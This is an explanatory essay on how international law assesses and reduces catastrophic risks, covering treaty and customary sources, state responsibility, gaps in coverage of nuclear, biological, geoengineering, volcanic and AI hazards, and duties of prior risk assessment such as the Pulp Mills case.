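# The strengths and weaknesses of international law in assessing and reducing catastrophic risk

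## What is international law, and what could it do about catastrophic risk?

International law is the body of rules that states accept as binding on one another. It covers war and weapons, trade, the oceans, outer space, the environment and the treatment of human beings. States make nearly all of it by signing agreements or by behaving over time as if a rule bound them. There is no world parliament to pass laws or world police force to enforce them.

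Some dangers cross borders so easily that no government can deal with them alone. Nuclear war, pandemics and climate change are familiar examples; engineered viruses and advanced artificial intelligence are newer ones. At their worst, they could kill a large share of humanity, or all of it. How much international law can do about dangers of that size depends on how it works in smaller cases. Suppose, for example, that a private laboratory in one country plans research that would make an influenza virus spread more easily, and the government next door fears a leak.

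### Where the rules come from

Unlike national law, international law has no legislature to pass statutes and no clear ranking of courts, as the Asia Pacific Forum notes, so lawyers have to piece the rules together from several kinds of evidence. They usually start with Article 38 of the Statute of the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the main court of the United Nations. Under that article, the court applies treaties, custom and, in the Statute's dated phrase, "the general principles of law recognized by civilized nations", and uses earlier judgments and the writings of scholars as aids.

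A treaty is a written agreement that binds only the states that have joined it. If the worried neighbour belongs to a treaty on laboratory safety but the laboratory's home state does not, the neighbour cannot hold the home state to it.

Customary international law has no single authoritative text. According to the UN General Assembly's 2018 resolution *Identification of customary international law*, a customary rule exists when state practice is widespread, representative and consistent, and states follow it out of a sense of legal right or obligation rather than courtesy. No minimum period applies, so custom can in principle form quickly, but there is little practice to examine for a technology that appeared last year. A treaty rule can also be custom. *The Cartography of Global Catastrophic Governance* (Rhodes and Kemp, 2024) points out that the 1925 Geneva Protocol's ban on using chemical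 and biological agents in war is now custom too, so it binds governments that never joined the later weapons conventions.

General principles are broad rules, such as good faith, that apply even without a treaty on the matter. Judges draw them largely from national legal systems, and the Peace Palace Library in The Hague describes them as a source for questions that neither treaty nor custom governs. Their main appeal in dealing with a new danger is that they can fill such gaps. But a principle as broad as good faith is not enough to determine how many containment barriers a virus laboratory needs.

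International law rests on the consent of states, though that consent is sometimes only implied. A state consents to a treaty by joining it. Silence usually counts as consent to a customary rule, but a state that objects openly and persistently while the rule is forming can avoid being bound by it.

Peremptory norms (*jus cogens*) are the exception. The International Law Commission, the UN's expert body for codifying international law, defines them in its *Draft conclusions on identification and legal consequences of peremptory norms* (2022) as norms that the international community of states as a whole accepts as allowing no departure. Acceptance by a very large and representative majority of states is enough, so no single government can veto a norm, and a government that persistently objects is still bound. A treaty that conflicts with such a norm is void. The Commission gives a non-exhaustive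 list of eight examples: the prohibitions of aggression, genocide, crimes against humanity, racial discrimination and apartheid, slavery, and torture, the basic rules of humanitarian law (the law of armed conflict), and the right of self-determination. Several of these norms forbid forms of mass killing, but none explicitly forbids running a serious risk of killing everyone.

Much of what governments agree about new technology is not binding. Declarations, guidelines and principles that states adopt without binding themselves are usually called soft law. Non-binding expert texts serve a similar purpose. Rhodes and Kemp cite the Tallinn Manual, which contains advice on how international law applies to cyberspace, and say that only NATO members have endorsed it. A state that ignores such a text commits a breach only if a binding rule requires the same thing.

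### What international courts can do

The neighbour could ask the ICJ to stop the experiment, but it would have to sue the home state rather than the laboratory, because only states can be parties to cases before the Court. The home state must also have accepted the Court's jurisdiction. It can do this by agreeing to submit the particular dispute, or by joining a treaty with a clause that sends disputes to the Court. It can also make a standing declaration that accepts jurisdiction over legal disputes with any other state that has done the same. These declarations are optional and do not always last. The United Nations lists those of Bolivia, Brazil and Colombia, among others, as terminated or expired.

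If the case goes ahead, the judges have some powers that matter for a danger that has not yet materialised. They can indicate provisional measures to protect either side's rights before the final decision. They can commission an expert inquiry, which is useful when the dispute depends on virology. They can also decide the case if the home state fails to appear, provided they are satisfied that they have jurisdiction and that the claim is sound. The judgment is final, but it binds only the parties, and only in that case, so a third country with an identical laboratory would have no duty to obey it, though it would have good reason to read it.

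The Court can also give an advisory opinion when a body authorized under the UN Charter, such as the General Assembly, asks it a legal question. There is no defendant, so no state has to accept jurisdiction first, but the opinion is not binding. In 1996, for example, the Court gave an opinion on the legality of the threat or use of nuclear weapons, a question that would have been very hard to bring before it as a lawsuit between two consenting states.

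### When a state is responsible

Now suppose that the virus escapes. The law of state responsibility determines whether the home state owes anyone anything. The standard statement of that law is the International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001). The articles are not a treaty. The General Assembly took note of them in December 2001, and the ICJ had already described their basic rule of attribution as customary. A claim has three steps: attribution, breach and reparation.

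Attribution is the question of whether conduct counts as the state's own. The conduct of any state organ counts, from a ministry to a provincial health office, even when officials exceed their authority. Private conduct normally counts only if the state instructed, directed or controlled it, or later adopted it. The Commission explains that the law limits responsibility to what the state does as an organisation, and respects the autonomy of people who act on their own account. An army laboratory's conduct would therefore count as the state's, but the private laboratory's would not unless the government directed the work.

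The home state can still be responsible for its own failure to act. In 1923 assassins killed the chairman and several members of an international boundary commission on Greek soil. The League of Nations referred the legal questions to a commission of jurists, which concluded that a state is responsible for such a crime only if it neglected to take all reasonable measures to prevent it and to bring the criminal to justice. Similarly, the International Law Commission says that a host state is not responsible for the acts of private individuals who seize an embassy, but is responsible for failing to take the necessary steps to protect it. By the same reasoning, the neighbour's best claim would be that regulators never inspected the laboratory, provided that some rule obliged them to.

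A breach is conduct that falls short of an obligation binding the state at the time. The 2001 articles do not list these obligations, which come from treaties, custom and general principles. Whether a breach requires harm, or an intent to cause it, depends on the particular obligation. National law is no defence, so the home state could not excuse a breach by showing that its parliament had licensed the experiment.

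States do have defences, however, including necessity. The *2001 Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (Centre for International Law, 2001) allow a state to plead necessity if breaking an obligation was the only way to protect an essential interest against "a grave and imminent peril". The state must not have contributed to the situation, and it must not seriously impair an essential interest of the states to which it owed the obligation, or of the international community. A government with an epidemic at its border might qualify, but one that wanted to act against a small yearly chance of catastrophe would struggle to show that the peril was imminent.

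A state responsible for a breach must end it if it is continuing, and must make reparation for the injury by restoring what existed before, paying compensation, or giving satisfaction, which can mean an acknowledgement or an apology. There is no bailiff to enforce these duties, but if the state refuses, an injured state may take countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful steps meant to push the wrongdoer back into compliance. This may be adequate for a damaged ship or a seized embassy. But nobody could restore a tenth of the world's population or compensate for its loss, and after extinction no state would be left to make or receive reparation. Against the worst risks, responsibility is useful only if the prospect of it changes what governments do beforehand, or if the breach comes before the disaster.

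### What counts as catastrophic

Researchers set very different thresholds for a global catastrophe. Rhodes and Kemp call a risk globally catastrophic if it could plausibly kill 10% or more of the world's population, which today would mean more than 800 million people. In their 2008 collection *Global Catastrophic Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković put the threshold somewhere between 10,000 and 10 million deaths. A pandemic that killed 20 million people would therefore be a global catastrophe by Bostrom and Ćirković's definition but fall far short of Rhodes and Kemp's threshold.

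Existential risk is the graver category. Rhodes and Kemp define it as any risk with plausible pathways to human extinction or to the drastic and permanent curtailment of societal progress. The Future of Humanity Institute (2017), then a research centre at Oxford, similarly included risks that could permanently curtail humanity's opportunity to flourish. Under both definitions, an existential catastrophe could leave survivors. A legal research project at the University of Freiburg uses "existential" only for the extinction of all human beings, and "global catastrophic" for risks that might kill or injure many people without threatening the survival of humankind. The project sorts risks for legal reasons, so that like cases are treated alike and limits on research are proportionate.

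"Catastrophic risk" and "existential risk" are researchers' categories. Treaties usually cover a particular weapon, disease or pollutant rather than any threat that could kill a given number of people, so international law has no separate branch on existential risk.

### The case for relying on the law, and the case against

International law might help governments both to assess catastrophic risks and to reduce them. Assessing a risk means finding out how likely a harm is and how bad it would be, and legal rules can help by requiring governments to carry out studies, share data or consult their neighbours. Reducing a risk means making the harm less likely or less severe, for instance through a ban, a cap or compulsory safeguards. Success at one does not guarantee success at the other. A treaty might require the home state to study the influenza experiment but leave it free to approve the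 experiment whatever the study found. Governments can also ban a weapon without agreeing on how likely it is that someone would use it.

*The Public International Law Perspective on Evaluating Existential Risks* (Vöneky, 2019) is a recorded talk from the 2018 Cambridge Conference on Catastrophic Risk by Silja Vöneky, a professor of international law at Freiburg. She said that environmental law, the law of the sea, the laws of war, human rights law and general international law all contain tools for assessing risk. She argued that international law has many gaps but still is, and should be, a basis for governing existential and global catastrophic risks.

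Anyone can test the "is" by looking for rules that apply, but the "should be" needs an argument. The University of Freiburg project argues that legal rules bind at least a substantial number of states, and that courts or other institutions can put them into effect. A voluntary code of ethics for virologists has neither advantage. The project proposes to fill gaps in the law with ethical principles that fit the existing legal order. Human rights law is one possible foundation. Voeneky (2018), the same scholar with her name spelled differently, argues in *Human Rights and Legitimate Governance of Existential and Global Catastrophic Risks* that the debate has neglected it.

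The main objection concerns the kind of event for which states designed international law, rather than missing rules. Sayapin (2026) argues in *International Law for a Fragile World* that they designed it for cases where an identifiable actor does something wrongful and the harm can be traced to that act. Climate change, pandemics and financial crises instead build up from countless actions, many of them lawful. They can tip suddenly, and past some threshold they are largely irreversible. Sayapin argues that the system failed on climate because the effects of lawful behaviour added up over decades, not because states secretly broke the rules. Before COVID-19, epidemiologists had warned about dense cities, global travel, industrial farming and weak health systems, and he finds that international law had little to offer on any of them. Once the virus had spread, the legal debate turned to border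 closures, emergency powers and delayed reporting. In his view, tougher sanctions would not solve the problem, because a sanction presupposes a forbidden act.

He would keep international law but put anticipation at its centre. He grants that some of the parts already exist, such as precaution, environmental impact assessment, early warning and reporting duties. But he complains that lawyers and governments often treat these as technical supplements, and that sovereignty and consent limit them. In a later post in the same series, Sayapin illustrates the problem of consent with gene drives, genetic changes that spread themselves through a wild population. If one state authorises a release, ecosystems across a whole region may change for generations, whether or not the neighbouring states agreed.

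The critique is strongest on harms that many states cause together. It fits nuclear war or a deliberate biological attack less well, because there would be a specific act and probably an identifiable actor, and the classical model's main problem would be that it works too late. But the existing rules on timing are more flexible than Sayapin suggests. Under Article 14 of the text reproduced by the Centre for International Law, a state with a duty to prevent a given event breaches that duty only when the event occurs, which is too late if the event is a catastrophe. Other duties can be breached earlier because, according to the International Law Commission's commentary, the moment of breach depends on the content of the obligation. A state that has promised to enact a particular law is in breach as soon as it fails to do so, and nobody has to show any damage. A duty to assess a laboratory before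 licensing it could work in the same way. So could a ceiling on each state's emissions, because exceeding it would be a traceable wrong even if nobody could trace a particular flood to a particular country.

The law of responsibility cannot create duties like these. Governments have to accept them first, and those whose arsenals, laboratories or emissions matter most are as free to refuse as any other. The need for consent therefore looks like a harder obstacle than the law's focus on breach and blame, and some of the gaps that Vöneky describes probably exist because states wanted them.

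## Which catastrophic risks does international law cover, and which does it miss?

Rhodes and Kemp, of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, have probably made the broadest attempt to identify the gaps in international law on catastrophic risk. They wrote their survey in 2019 for the Global Challenges Foundation, and the version published in 2024 still describes the situation in 2019.

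They took most of their hazards from an earlier report by the foundation and settled the list with colleagues. The list has eight entries: nuclear war, pandemics together with biological and chemical weapons, climate change, solar geoengineering, asteroid impacts, super-volcanic eruptions, AI, and risks that nobody has identified yet. For each entry, they mapped the institutions that deal with it and recorded what those institutions cover, what they leave out and what needs attention. They looked well beyond treaties because networks of scientists are the main groups dealing with some hazards. They also examined inequality and ecological collapse, which they treat as conditions that make societies more vulnerable to any shock. They describe the maps as representative rather than exhaustive, and they estimated the size of each gap by judgement rather than measurement.

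They found plenty of law on nuclear weapons and climate change, but judged most of it inadequate. The institutions often lack clear means of enforcement, and each state still has reasons to leave the effort to others. They found hardly any law on solar geoengineering, supervolcanoes or catastrophic uses of AI. Coverage of ecological collapse was uneven. They rated the ozone treaties as effective, but found that states had largely neglected nitrogen, phosphorus, freshwater and airborne particles. No central body was responsible for foreseeing global catastrophic risks or had the power to coordinate responses to them.

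Some memberships have changed since 2019, and a few new texts have appeared. The last column below lists the gaps that Rhodes and Kemp found, except where a later date appears.

| Hazard | Main binding instruments | Who is outside them | What is missing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear war | Non-Proliferation Treaty; Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. New START expired in February 2026, and the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has never entered into force | India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea says it has left. No nuclear-armed state has joined the prohibition treaty | Cuts deep enough to rule out a nuclear winter; preparation for the aftermath of a large war |
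| Biological and chemical weapons | 1925 Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention; Chemical Weapons Convention | Israel and Egypt are parties to neither convention | Verification of the biological convention; capacity to keep up with new science |
| Pandemics | International Health Regulations, amended in 2024 | The United States rejected the 2024 amendments and left the World Health Organization (WHO) in January 2026 | National capacity to detect and contain outbreaks. The WHO Pandemic Agreement of 2025 is not yet in force |
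| Climate change | UN Framework Convention on Climate Change; Paris Agreement | The United States left the Paris Agreement in January 2026. Iran never ratified it | A response to tipping points or extreme warming; limits on extracting fossil fuels |
| Solar geoengineering | ENMOD Convention, for hostile uses only | Civilian users in every state | Binding rules on civilian research and deployment |
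| Asteroids | General space treaties; no treaty on impacts | Not applicable to impacts | Preparation for an impact that nobody manages to prevent |
| Supervolcanoes | None | Not applicable | A responsible organisation; common alert levels; full monitoring; preparedness |
| AI | None on catastrophic uses. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law | Most states, including China | Binding limits on military AI, AI-enabled cyberattacks and highly capable systems |

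Broad legal coverage of a risk is weak evidence that the world is safe from it. In a survey finished just before COVID-19, Rhodes and Kemp called the breadth of the rules on disease good, since the rules cover natural outbreaks, accidents and attacks affecting people, animals and plants. But they called the capacity to contain an outbreak inadequate, citing the 2019 Global Health Security Index, which found no country fully prepared. They also noted that in the 2009 influenza pandemic governments had put their own populations ahead of an effective global response. COVID-19 showed that they were right to worry about capacity, and the breadth of the rules did not make up for that weakness.

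### Four kinds of gap

The last two columns of the table mix several different failures. It helps to separate them, because they need different remedies.

International law has no rules for some hazards, and supervolcanoes are the clearest case. Rhodes and Kemp cite an estimate of roughly one super-eruption every 17,000 years, compared with one globally catastrophic asteroid impact every several hundred thousand years. Yet no global organisation has a mandate to manage volcanic risk, and countries do not share a standard system of alert levels. The cooperation that exists is scientific, such as a network of 80 observatories in 33 countries. Even there, scientists may withhold new data from the shared database for two years.

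Asteroids have no treaty of their own either, but states coordinate work on them mainly through the UN Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, which had 92 member states in 2019 and sends its recommendations to the General Assembly. The International Asteroid Warning Network shares observations. A separate Space Mission Planning Advisory Group, open to states that can contribute to a space mission, works on deflection. Rhodes and Kemp thought this arrangement worked well for finding and tracking objects and for planning how to deflect one. An object more than a kilometre wide could cool the whole planet, and they thought even one 140 metres wide might indirectly have global effects.

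In January 2025, the network issued a warning about asteroid 2024 YR4, whose estimated chance of hitting Earth in 2032 had passed 1%. The asteroid was far too small to threaten civilisation, and further observations soon showed that it was not a danger to Earth. The warning reached governments even though there is no treaty on asteroid impacts. The weakness of this arrangement is that much of the work depends on national programmes, especially those funded by NASA, and no treaty obliges the United States to keep paying for them.

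In other cases, a rule exists but a state whose participation matters has not accepted it. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons bans nuclear weapons completely, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it. Better drafting would not persuade these states, because they object to the treaty's purpose.

A treaty may also fail to reach private actors. It binds governments, so it affects a company or laboratory only if a government passes a law and enforces it. Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, is meant to close this gap for weapons by requiring every UN member to have laws that stop private groups from acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological arms. The resolution does little about accidents at laboratories doing lawful medical research, because those laboratories are not trying to acquire weapons.

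Most of the law on catastrophe deals with prevention, and much less of it with preparedness, response or recovery. Rhodes and Kemp found many agreements meant to prevent nuclear war but very little on what would follow one, apart from general promises to assist states that come under attack. Similarly, climate law covers cutting emissions and adapting to expected warming, but it has no dedicated mechanism for responding rapidly if an ice sheet or a rainforest seems about to pass a tipping point, or for recovering from a climate catastrophe that nobody foresaw. The UN's general agreement on disasters, the Sendai Framework for 2015 to 2030, focuses on natural hazards well below the global catastrophic scale.

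This may be the most efficient gap to work on, because the same arrangements for food and infrastructure would be useful after a large asteroid impact, a super-eruption or a nuclear war, each of which could darken the sky and ruin harvests. Rhodes and Kemp similarly argue that states should look for unknown risks but give higher priority to general preparedness, because it also helps against known ones.

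### Bioengineering: three treaties and one laboratory

The private influenza laboratory is a good test of international law's coverage because three treaties seem to apply to it. Pathogens have escaped from laboratories before. Baum and Wilson (2013), in *The Ethics of Global Catastrophic Risk from Dual-Use Bioengineering*, recall that foot-and-mouth disease apparently escaped through a leaky pipe in Britain in 2007, and that people caught SARS from laboratories in 2003. In 2011 scientists engineered the H5N1 bird flu virus to spread through the air. The natural virus had killed about 60% of the people with reported infections. The engineered virus never left the laboratory, and defenders of the research said it would help the world prepare for a natural mutation.

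Wilson's *Minimizing Global Catastrophic and Existential Risks from Emerging Technologies through International Law* examines which treaties would control this kind of research. Its information dates from 2012.

Wilson began with the Convention on Biological Diversity. Article 8(g) requires each party, "as far as possible and appropriate", to regulate, manage or control the risks from using and releasing living modified organisms. The convention does not define those organisms, so he borrowed a definition from its Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety: any living organism with a new combination of genetic material made by modern biotechnology. The protocol counts viruses as living organisms. It also calls work inside a sealed laboratory "contained use", so Wilson concluded that such work is a "use" under the convention too, even though it is not a release. On this reading, a government that left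 the influenza laboratory unregulated could be in breach of the convention.

That reading is generous, because Article 8(g) covers organisms likely to have environmental effects that could harm biodiversity, and mentions human health only as an additional consideration. A virus that killed people but spared other species would not clearly be covered. Even if it were, the convention does not specify laboratory safety measures, staff training or inspections, and it has no mechanism for enforcing the duty.

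The Cartagena Protocol is more detailed, but it is mostly about trade. Wilson read it as covering only activities that cross a border, which would exclude an experiment conducted entirely within one country. Lawyers could dispute this reading, since Article 2 requires parties to ensure that people develop and handle modified organisms in ways that prevent or reduce risks. But it too lets each government choose its own measures. If an organism accidentally escapes abroad, the home state must notify the countries the organism may affect, but by then it is too late to prevent the outbreak.

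The protocol's rules on risk assessment leave countries just as much discretion. Assessors estimate how likely harm is and how bad it would be, then recommend whether the risk is acceptable. National authorities make the final decision, and according to expert guidance under the protocol, they usually make it at a political level. As an example of how countries differ, Wilson cited genetically modified crops, which the United States, Argentina and Canada grow widely and many European countries resist. Such differences may be tolerable for maize, but with a pandemic virus the most permissive country would in effect set the level of risk for everyone.

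A supplementary protocol on liability for damage from modified organisms requires some action before damage occurs, but only when damage is significantly likely without a timely response. A very small chance of an enormous disaster would not meet that test, even if the expected number of deaths were high.

The Biological Weapons Convention restricts biological agents according to their purpose. It forbids states to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire agents of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification. Research meant to prepare a vaccine is therefore lawful even if it is dangerous. The convention also bans helping others to obtain weapons, but it protects exchanges of materials and information for peaceful purposes. In 2006 and 2011 the parties called on one another to improve laboratory safety, but those calls are not binding. The convention has no inspectors. States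 negotiated an inspection protocol for seven years, until the Bush administration pulled out in 2001. The Obama administration also opposed the protocol, arguing that a state could easily disguise weapons work as legitimate research.

Much has changed since Wilson wrote. The liability protocol had two accessions in 2012 and entered into force in 2018. The Biological Weapons Convention had 165 parties then and has more than 185 now. In 2022 its members set up a working group whose subjects include compliance and verification, but the convention still has no verification regime. Also in 2022, the parties to the biodiversity convention adopted the non-binding Kunming-Montreal framework, whose Target 17 calls on all countries to carry out the biosafety measures in the convention's Article 8(g). The United States, which has some of the world's most advanced laboratories, is still not a party to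 the biodiversity convention or the Cartagena Protocol.

Fewer states now remain outside the ban on biological weapons, but international law covers private laboratories little better than it did when Wilson wrote. A government that has joined the relevant treaty has a vague duty to control the laboratories in its country, and nobody outside the country has the job of checking.

### Solar geoengineering: a ban on the wrong use

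Solar geoengineering means reflecting some sunlight back into space to cool the Earth, for instance by spraying fine particles into the stratosphere. A single country could do this and affect all the others. Rhodes and Kemp found a large cluster of treaties that might be relevant, but none of them was written to address solar geoengineering.

The closest treaty is the Environmental Modification Convention of 1976, usually known as ENMOD. States agreed to it after the United States had tried to use weather modification as a weapon in the Vietnam War. Each party promises not to injure another party through hostile use of techniques that have widespread, long-lasting or severe effects. By 1979, American research on weather modification had fallen sharply. Rhodes and Kemp take this as apparent evidence of the treaty's success, although the timing alone cannot show that the treaty caused the fall.

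Because the convention covers only "hostile" uses, it is nearly useless in the most likely cases. For example, a government might cool the planet to protect its own harvests and weaken the monsoon in another country, causing great harm without hostile intent. The preamble even says that peaceful environmental modification could benefit present and future generations.

In 2010 the members of the biodiversity convention decided that no climate-related geoengineering that may affect biodiversity should take place until there was an adequate scientific basis for it and the risks had been properly considered. They made an exception for small research studies in controlled settings. In 2016 they reaffirmed the decision and added that more research was needed on possible effects and on governance. The decisions are not binding, although some people call them a de facto moratorium. The convention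 also lacks enforcement mechanisms, and the United States, one of the countries most likely to develop the technology, is not a member. In 2024 governments at the UN Environment Assembly could not even agree to set up an expert group on the subject.

A binding rule exists on paper in the London Protocol, a treaty about dumping waste at sea. In 2013 its parties adopted an amendment on marine geoengineering. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, defines this in *Marine geoengineering* as deliberate intervention in the marine environment to manipulate natural processes, with the potential for harmful effects. Under the new Article 6bis, parties may not allow anyone to place matter in the sea for geoengineering activities listed in an annex, unless the annex provides for a permit. The only activity listed so far is ocean fertilisation, which feeds plankton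 so that they absorb carbon dioxide, and permits are available only for legitimate scientific research. IMO's summary describes the amendment as a ban on all marine geoengineering except what is listed, but the article applies only to listed activities.

The amendment has not entered into force. Two thirds of the parties must accept it, according to MarineLink's *Marine Geo-engineering to be Regulated*, which counted 43 parties in 2013, so it needed 29 acceptances at the time. In 2025 IMO listed nine: Australia, Croatia, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and the United Kingdom. That year the parties drew up a work plan to attract more acceptances and expressed concern about the growing number of marine geoengineering projects, including some by private companies.

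Meanwhile, in October 2026 they adopted guidance frameworks for assessing research into ocean fertilisation, adding alkaline substances to seawater, and sinking plant matter (PortNews, *IMO adopts assessment frameworks for three marine geoengineering methods*, 2026). Governments are to use the frameworks to decide, case by case, whether a project is real research and whether it can proceed without unacceptable risk. The frameworks do not give general permission for commercial projects (La Prensa, *OMI establece nuevas reglas para evaluar proyectos de geoingeniería marina*, 2026).

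All three of those methods remove carbon dioxide rather than reflect sunlight. Spraying sea salt from ships to brighten low clouds is closer to the Protocol's subject, but it is not on the amendment's list. Spraying particles into the stratosphere would hardly count as placing matter in the sea. A company that wanted to do this would therefore face no treaty written to stop it, though it would have to consider national law and perhaps the general duty of states to prevent harm across borders.

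### Is fragmentation only a weakness?

Rhodes and Kemp describe the whole system as fragmented, mostly as a criticism. International bodies are short of money and slow to take on new threats. Poorer states cannot send delegates to every meeting. Separate treaties can contradict one another. For example, the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty forbids nuclear explosions in outer space, so a party that used a nuclear device to deflect an asteroid would have to explain why it had not breached the treaty.

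Their own maps also show helpful overlaps. The Biological Weapons Convention does not list use among its forbidden acts, but it covers use by referring to the Geneva Protocol, whose ban is also customary international law. Toxins fall under both the biological and the chemical convention. This matters because in 2019 the chemical convention's organisation had about 500 staff and an inspection system, while the biological convention had a three-person support unit. Disease surveillance is useful whether an outbreak is natural, accidental or deliberate, and WHO has agreed to support the UN Secretary-General's investigations of alleged biological attacks. Seismic stations built to detect nuclear tests may also help scientists notice volcanic unrest, although the test-ban treaty that provides for them is not in force.

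Overlapping treaties back each other up when they fail for different reasons. A state that stays out of one convention may still belong to the other, and hospitals may detect an attack that inspectors miss. The influenza laboratory is a harder case because all three treaties are weak there, and a fourth with the same exceptions would not help. The Cartagena Protocol is weak on research that stays inside one country, and the weapons convention permits research with a peaceful aim. The biodiversity convention might apply to the laboratory but sets no standards for it.

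Wilson would replace the existing patchwork of treaties with a single treaty on bioengineering, nanotechnology and AI, with laboratory safeguards, a body of experts and oversight of dangerous publications. He argues that these technologies will increasingly merge, and that uneven rules give people a reason to move to more permissive countries. Richard Seed, an American physicist who wanted to clone a human being, threatened to do it in Mexico or Japan if the United States banned it. This is a good argument for common rules, but the treaty would need the consent of the same governments that stayed out of the existing ones or blocked inspections. If they refused, there would be no other treaty to fall back on.

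When several forums exist, a state that loses in one can at least try another. *Countries again delay decision on global fee for shipping emissions* (WSOC-TV, 2026) reports that in December 2026 governments at the International Maritime Organization again put off a decision on charging ships for greenhouse gases above a set limit, a year after the United States threatened sanctions and visa restrictions against countries that backed a fee. Tuvalu's transport minister said his country would consider going elsewhere, including to the International Court of Justice. The Court could clarify what states owe one another over emissions, but it cannot adopt a fuel standard or set a price for shipowners to pay.

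## How does international law make states assess a danger before they act?

A government that is free to permit a dangerous activity may still have to study it first. Such duties exist in environmental law, trade law, the laws of war and health law. They developed separately, so they differ in what triggers them and in whether anyone outside the government sees the result.

| Tool | Trigger | Who assesses | What they must consider | Who can review the result |
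| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Impact assessment under customary law | A planned activity that risks significant harm across a border | The home state, usually through the operator | Effects on other states; each state settles the details | An international court, if both states accept its jurisdiction |
| Espoo Convention (1991, mostly European members) | A listed type of project that is likely to have significant effects across a border | The home state, usually through the developer | Nine items, including alternatives and gaps in knowledge | An inquiry commission and a compliance committee |
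| High Seas Treaty (in force since 2026) | An activity whose effects on the ocean may be more than minor or transitory, or which nobody understands well | The state that controls the activity, usually through the company | Likely effects and ways to prevent or reduce them | Other parties can raise concerns, and a scientific body can make recommendations |
| Sanitary agreement of the World Trade Organization (WTO) | A health restriction on imports that is stricter than international standards | The importing state | Scientific evidence about pests, diseases or unsafe food | WTO panels |
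| Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety | The first shipment of a living modified organism for release into the environment | The importing state, or the exporter at its request | Likelihood and consequences of harm to biodiversity, and risks to human health | No outside body can overrule the importing state's decision under the protocol |
| Article 36 of Additional Protocol I (1977), on new weapons | The study, development, acquisition or adoption of a new weapon | The state itself | Whether using the weapon would break international law | Nobody outside the state |
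| International Health Regulations | A health event that national authorities have detected | National health authorities | Four questions about severity and spread | The World Health Organization (WHO) |

Townley (2018), in *The Rise of Risk in International Law*, points out that risk can legally oblige a state to act, as when a planned factory might poison a neighbour's river. It can also authorise a state to do something that would otherwise be unlawful, such as blocking imports that might carry disease.

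Townley also separates "known" risk, where someone can measure the probability and the harm, from "unknown" risk, where information about either is missing. Russian roulette is a known risk, and the arrival of a foreign species in an ecosystem is an unknown one. He accepts that there is no sharp line between the two. Most catastrophic risks from new technology are near the unknown end, which is a problem because several of these duties begin only after somebody has recognised a risk.

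### What counts as a risk

The International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities, with commentaries* (2001) contain the most useful definition of risk for catastrophes. They cover lawful activities that risk causing significant harm in another state through their physical consequences. Under Article 2, such risks include a high probability of significant harm and "a low probability of causing disastrous transboundary harm". The commentary defines risk as the combined effect of an accident's likelihood and severity. This combined effect must be significant, so the articles don't cover a very low probability of harm that is significant but not disastrous.

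Suppose that a chemical plant has a 1-in-10 chance of an accident that would kill 1,000 people across the border. The private influenza laboratory has a 1-in-a-million chance of starting a pandemic that would kill 100 million. The expected number of deaths, which is the probability multiplied by the death toll, is the same:

- Chemical plant: 1/10 × 1,000 = 100
- Laboratory: 1/1,000,000 × 100,000,000 = 100

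The Commission's definition can cover both the plant and the laboratory. The plant fits the first description, if 1 in 10 counts as a high probability, and the laboratory fits the second. A regulator who looked only at likelihood would worry about the plant and ignore the laboratory, whose accident is 100,000 times less likely.

But the definition has no numerical threshold. The Commission did not put figures on "low" or "disastrous", or say that anyone should multiply the probability by the harm. It left "significant" to be judged case by case and acknowledged that the answer may change as knowledge and values change. Suppose the laboratory had a 1 in a billion chance of causing a disaster that killed 100 million people. The expected toll would be 0.1 deaths. Its government could call that risk too remote to matter, the neighbour could reply that 100 million deaths are disastrous at any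 probability, and the definition would not settle the dispute.

The test is at least objective. It depends on what a properly informed observer knew or should have known, so a government cannot escape the articles by underestimating a danger. The government also has a continuing duty to identify risky activities, because a safe activity can become dangerous. The Commission gives the example of a reservoir that becomes dangerous after an earthquake.

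The requirement of physical consequences excludes a financial crisis caused by one country's monetary policy. Under the same requirement, the articles could cover an accidental explosion at a nuclear arsenal, but they would not make a government assess the chance that its arsenal leads to a nuclear war. According to the commentary, stockpiling weapons does not by itself lead to their use in war, but the explosives may create a risk of "disastrous misadventure".

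Under the articles, the laboratory's home state would have to require a permit and base its decision on an assessment of the possible harm abroad. Operators normally write these assessments under government guidelines. The International Law Commission presumes that the state will appoint an authority to evaluate them and will accept responsibility for that authority's conclusions. If the assessment shows a risk, the state must notify the countries likely to be affected, send them the data, and wait up to six months for their response before it decides. Those countries can also ask for consultations, which both sides must conduct in good faith. The Commission deliberately gave them no veto, so if the talks fail, the home state can go ahead, provided that it takes their interests into account.

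Requiring a state to notify the countries that a project could harm suits a smelter near a border. A pandemic virus that escaped from a laboratory could reach almost any country, so the laboratory's home state would have to notify most of the world.

The articles are not a treaty, so they bind states only so far as they reflect customary international law. The UN General Assembly took note of them, according to Pemmaraju's *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (2023). The International Law Commission's web page *Prevention of transboundary damage from hazardous activities*, last updated in 2015, lists no treaty based on them.

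### The pulp mill that stayed open

The clearest support for a duty to assess under customary international law came in the International Court of Justice's *Case Concerning Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay* (2010). The river forms the border between Argentina and Uruguay. In 2005, Uruguay authorised one of the world's largest pulp mills on its bank, over Argentina's strenuous objections. The mill began operating in November 2007 (Payne, 2010, *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay*). A 1975 treaty between the two countries required Uruguay to inform a joint river commission, notify Argentina and negotiate before it allowed the work.

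The Court said that impact assessment had become so widely accepted that it "may now be considered a requirement under general international law". The duty applies where a proposed industrial activity may have a significant adverse impact across a border, especially on a shared resource. In *The World Court's Ongoing Contribution to International Water Law*, McIntyre reads the judgment as making assessment an essential requirement of customary law.

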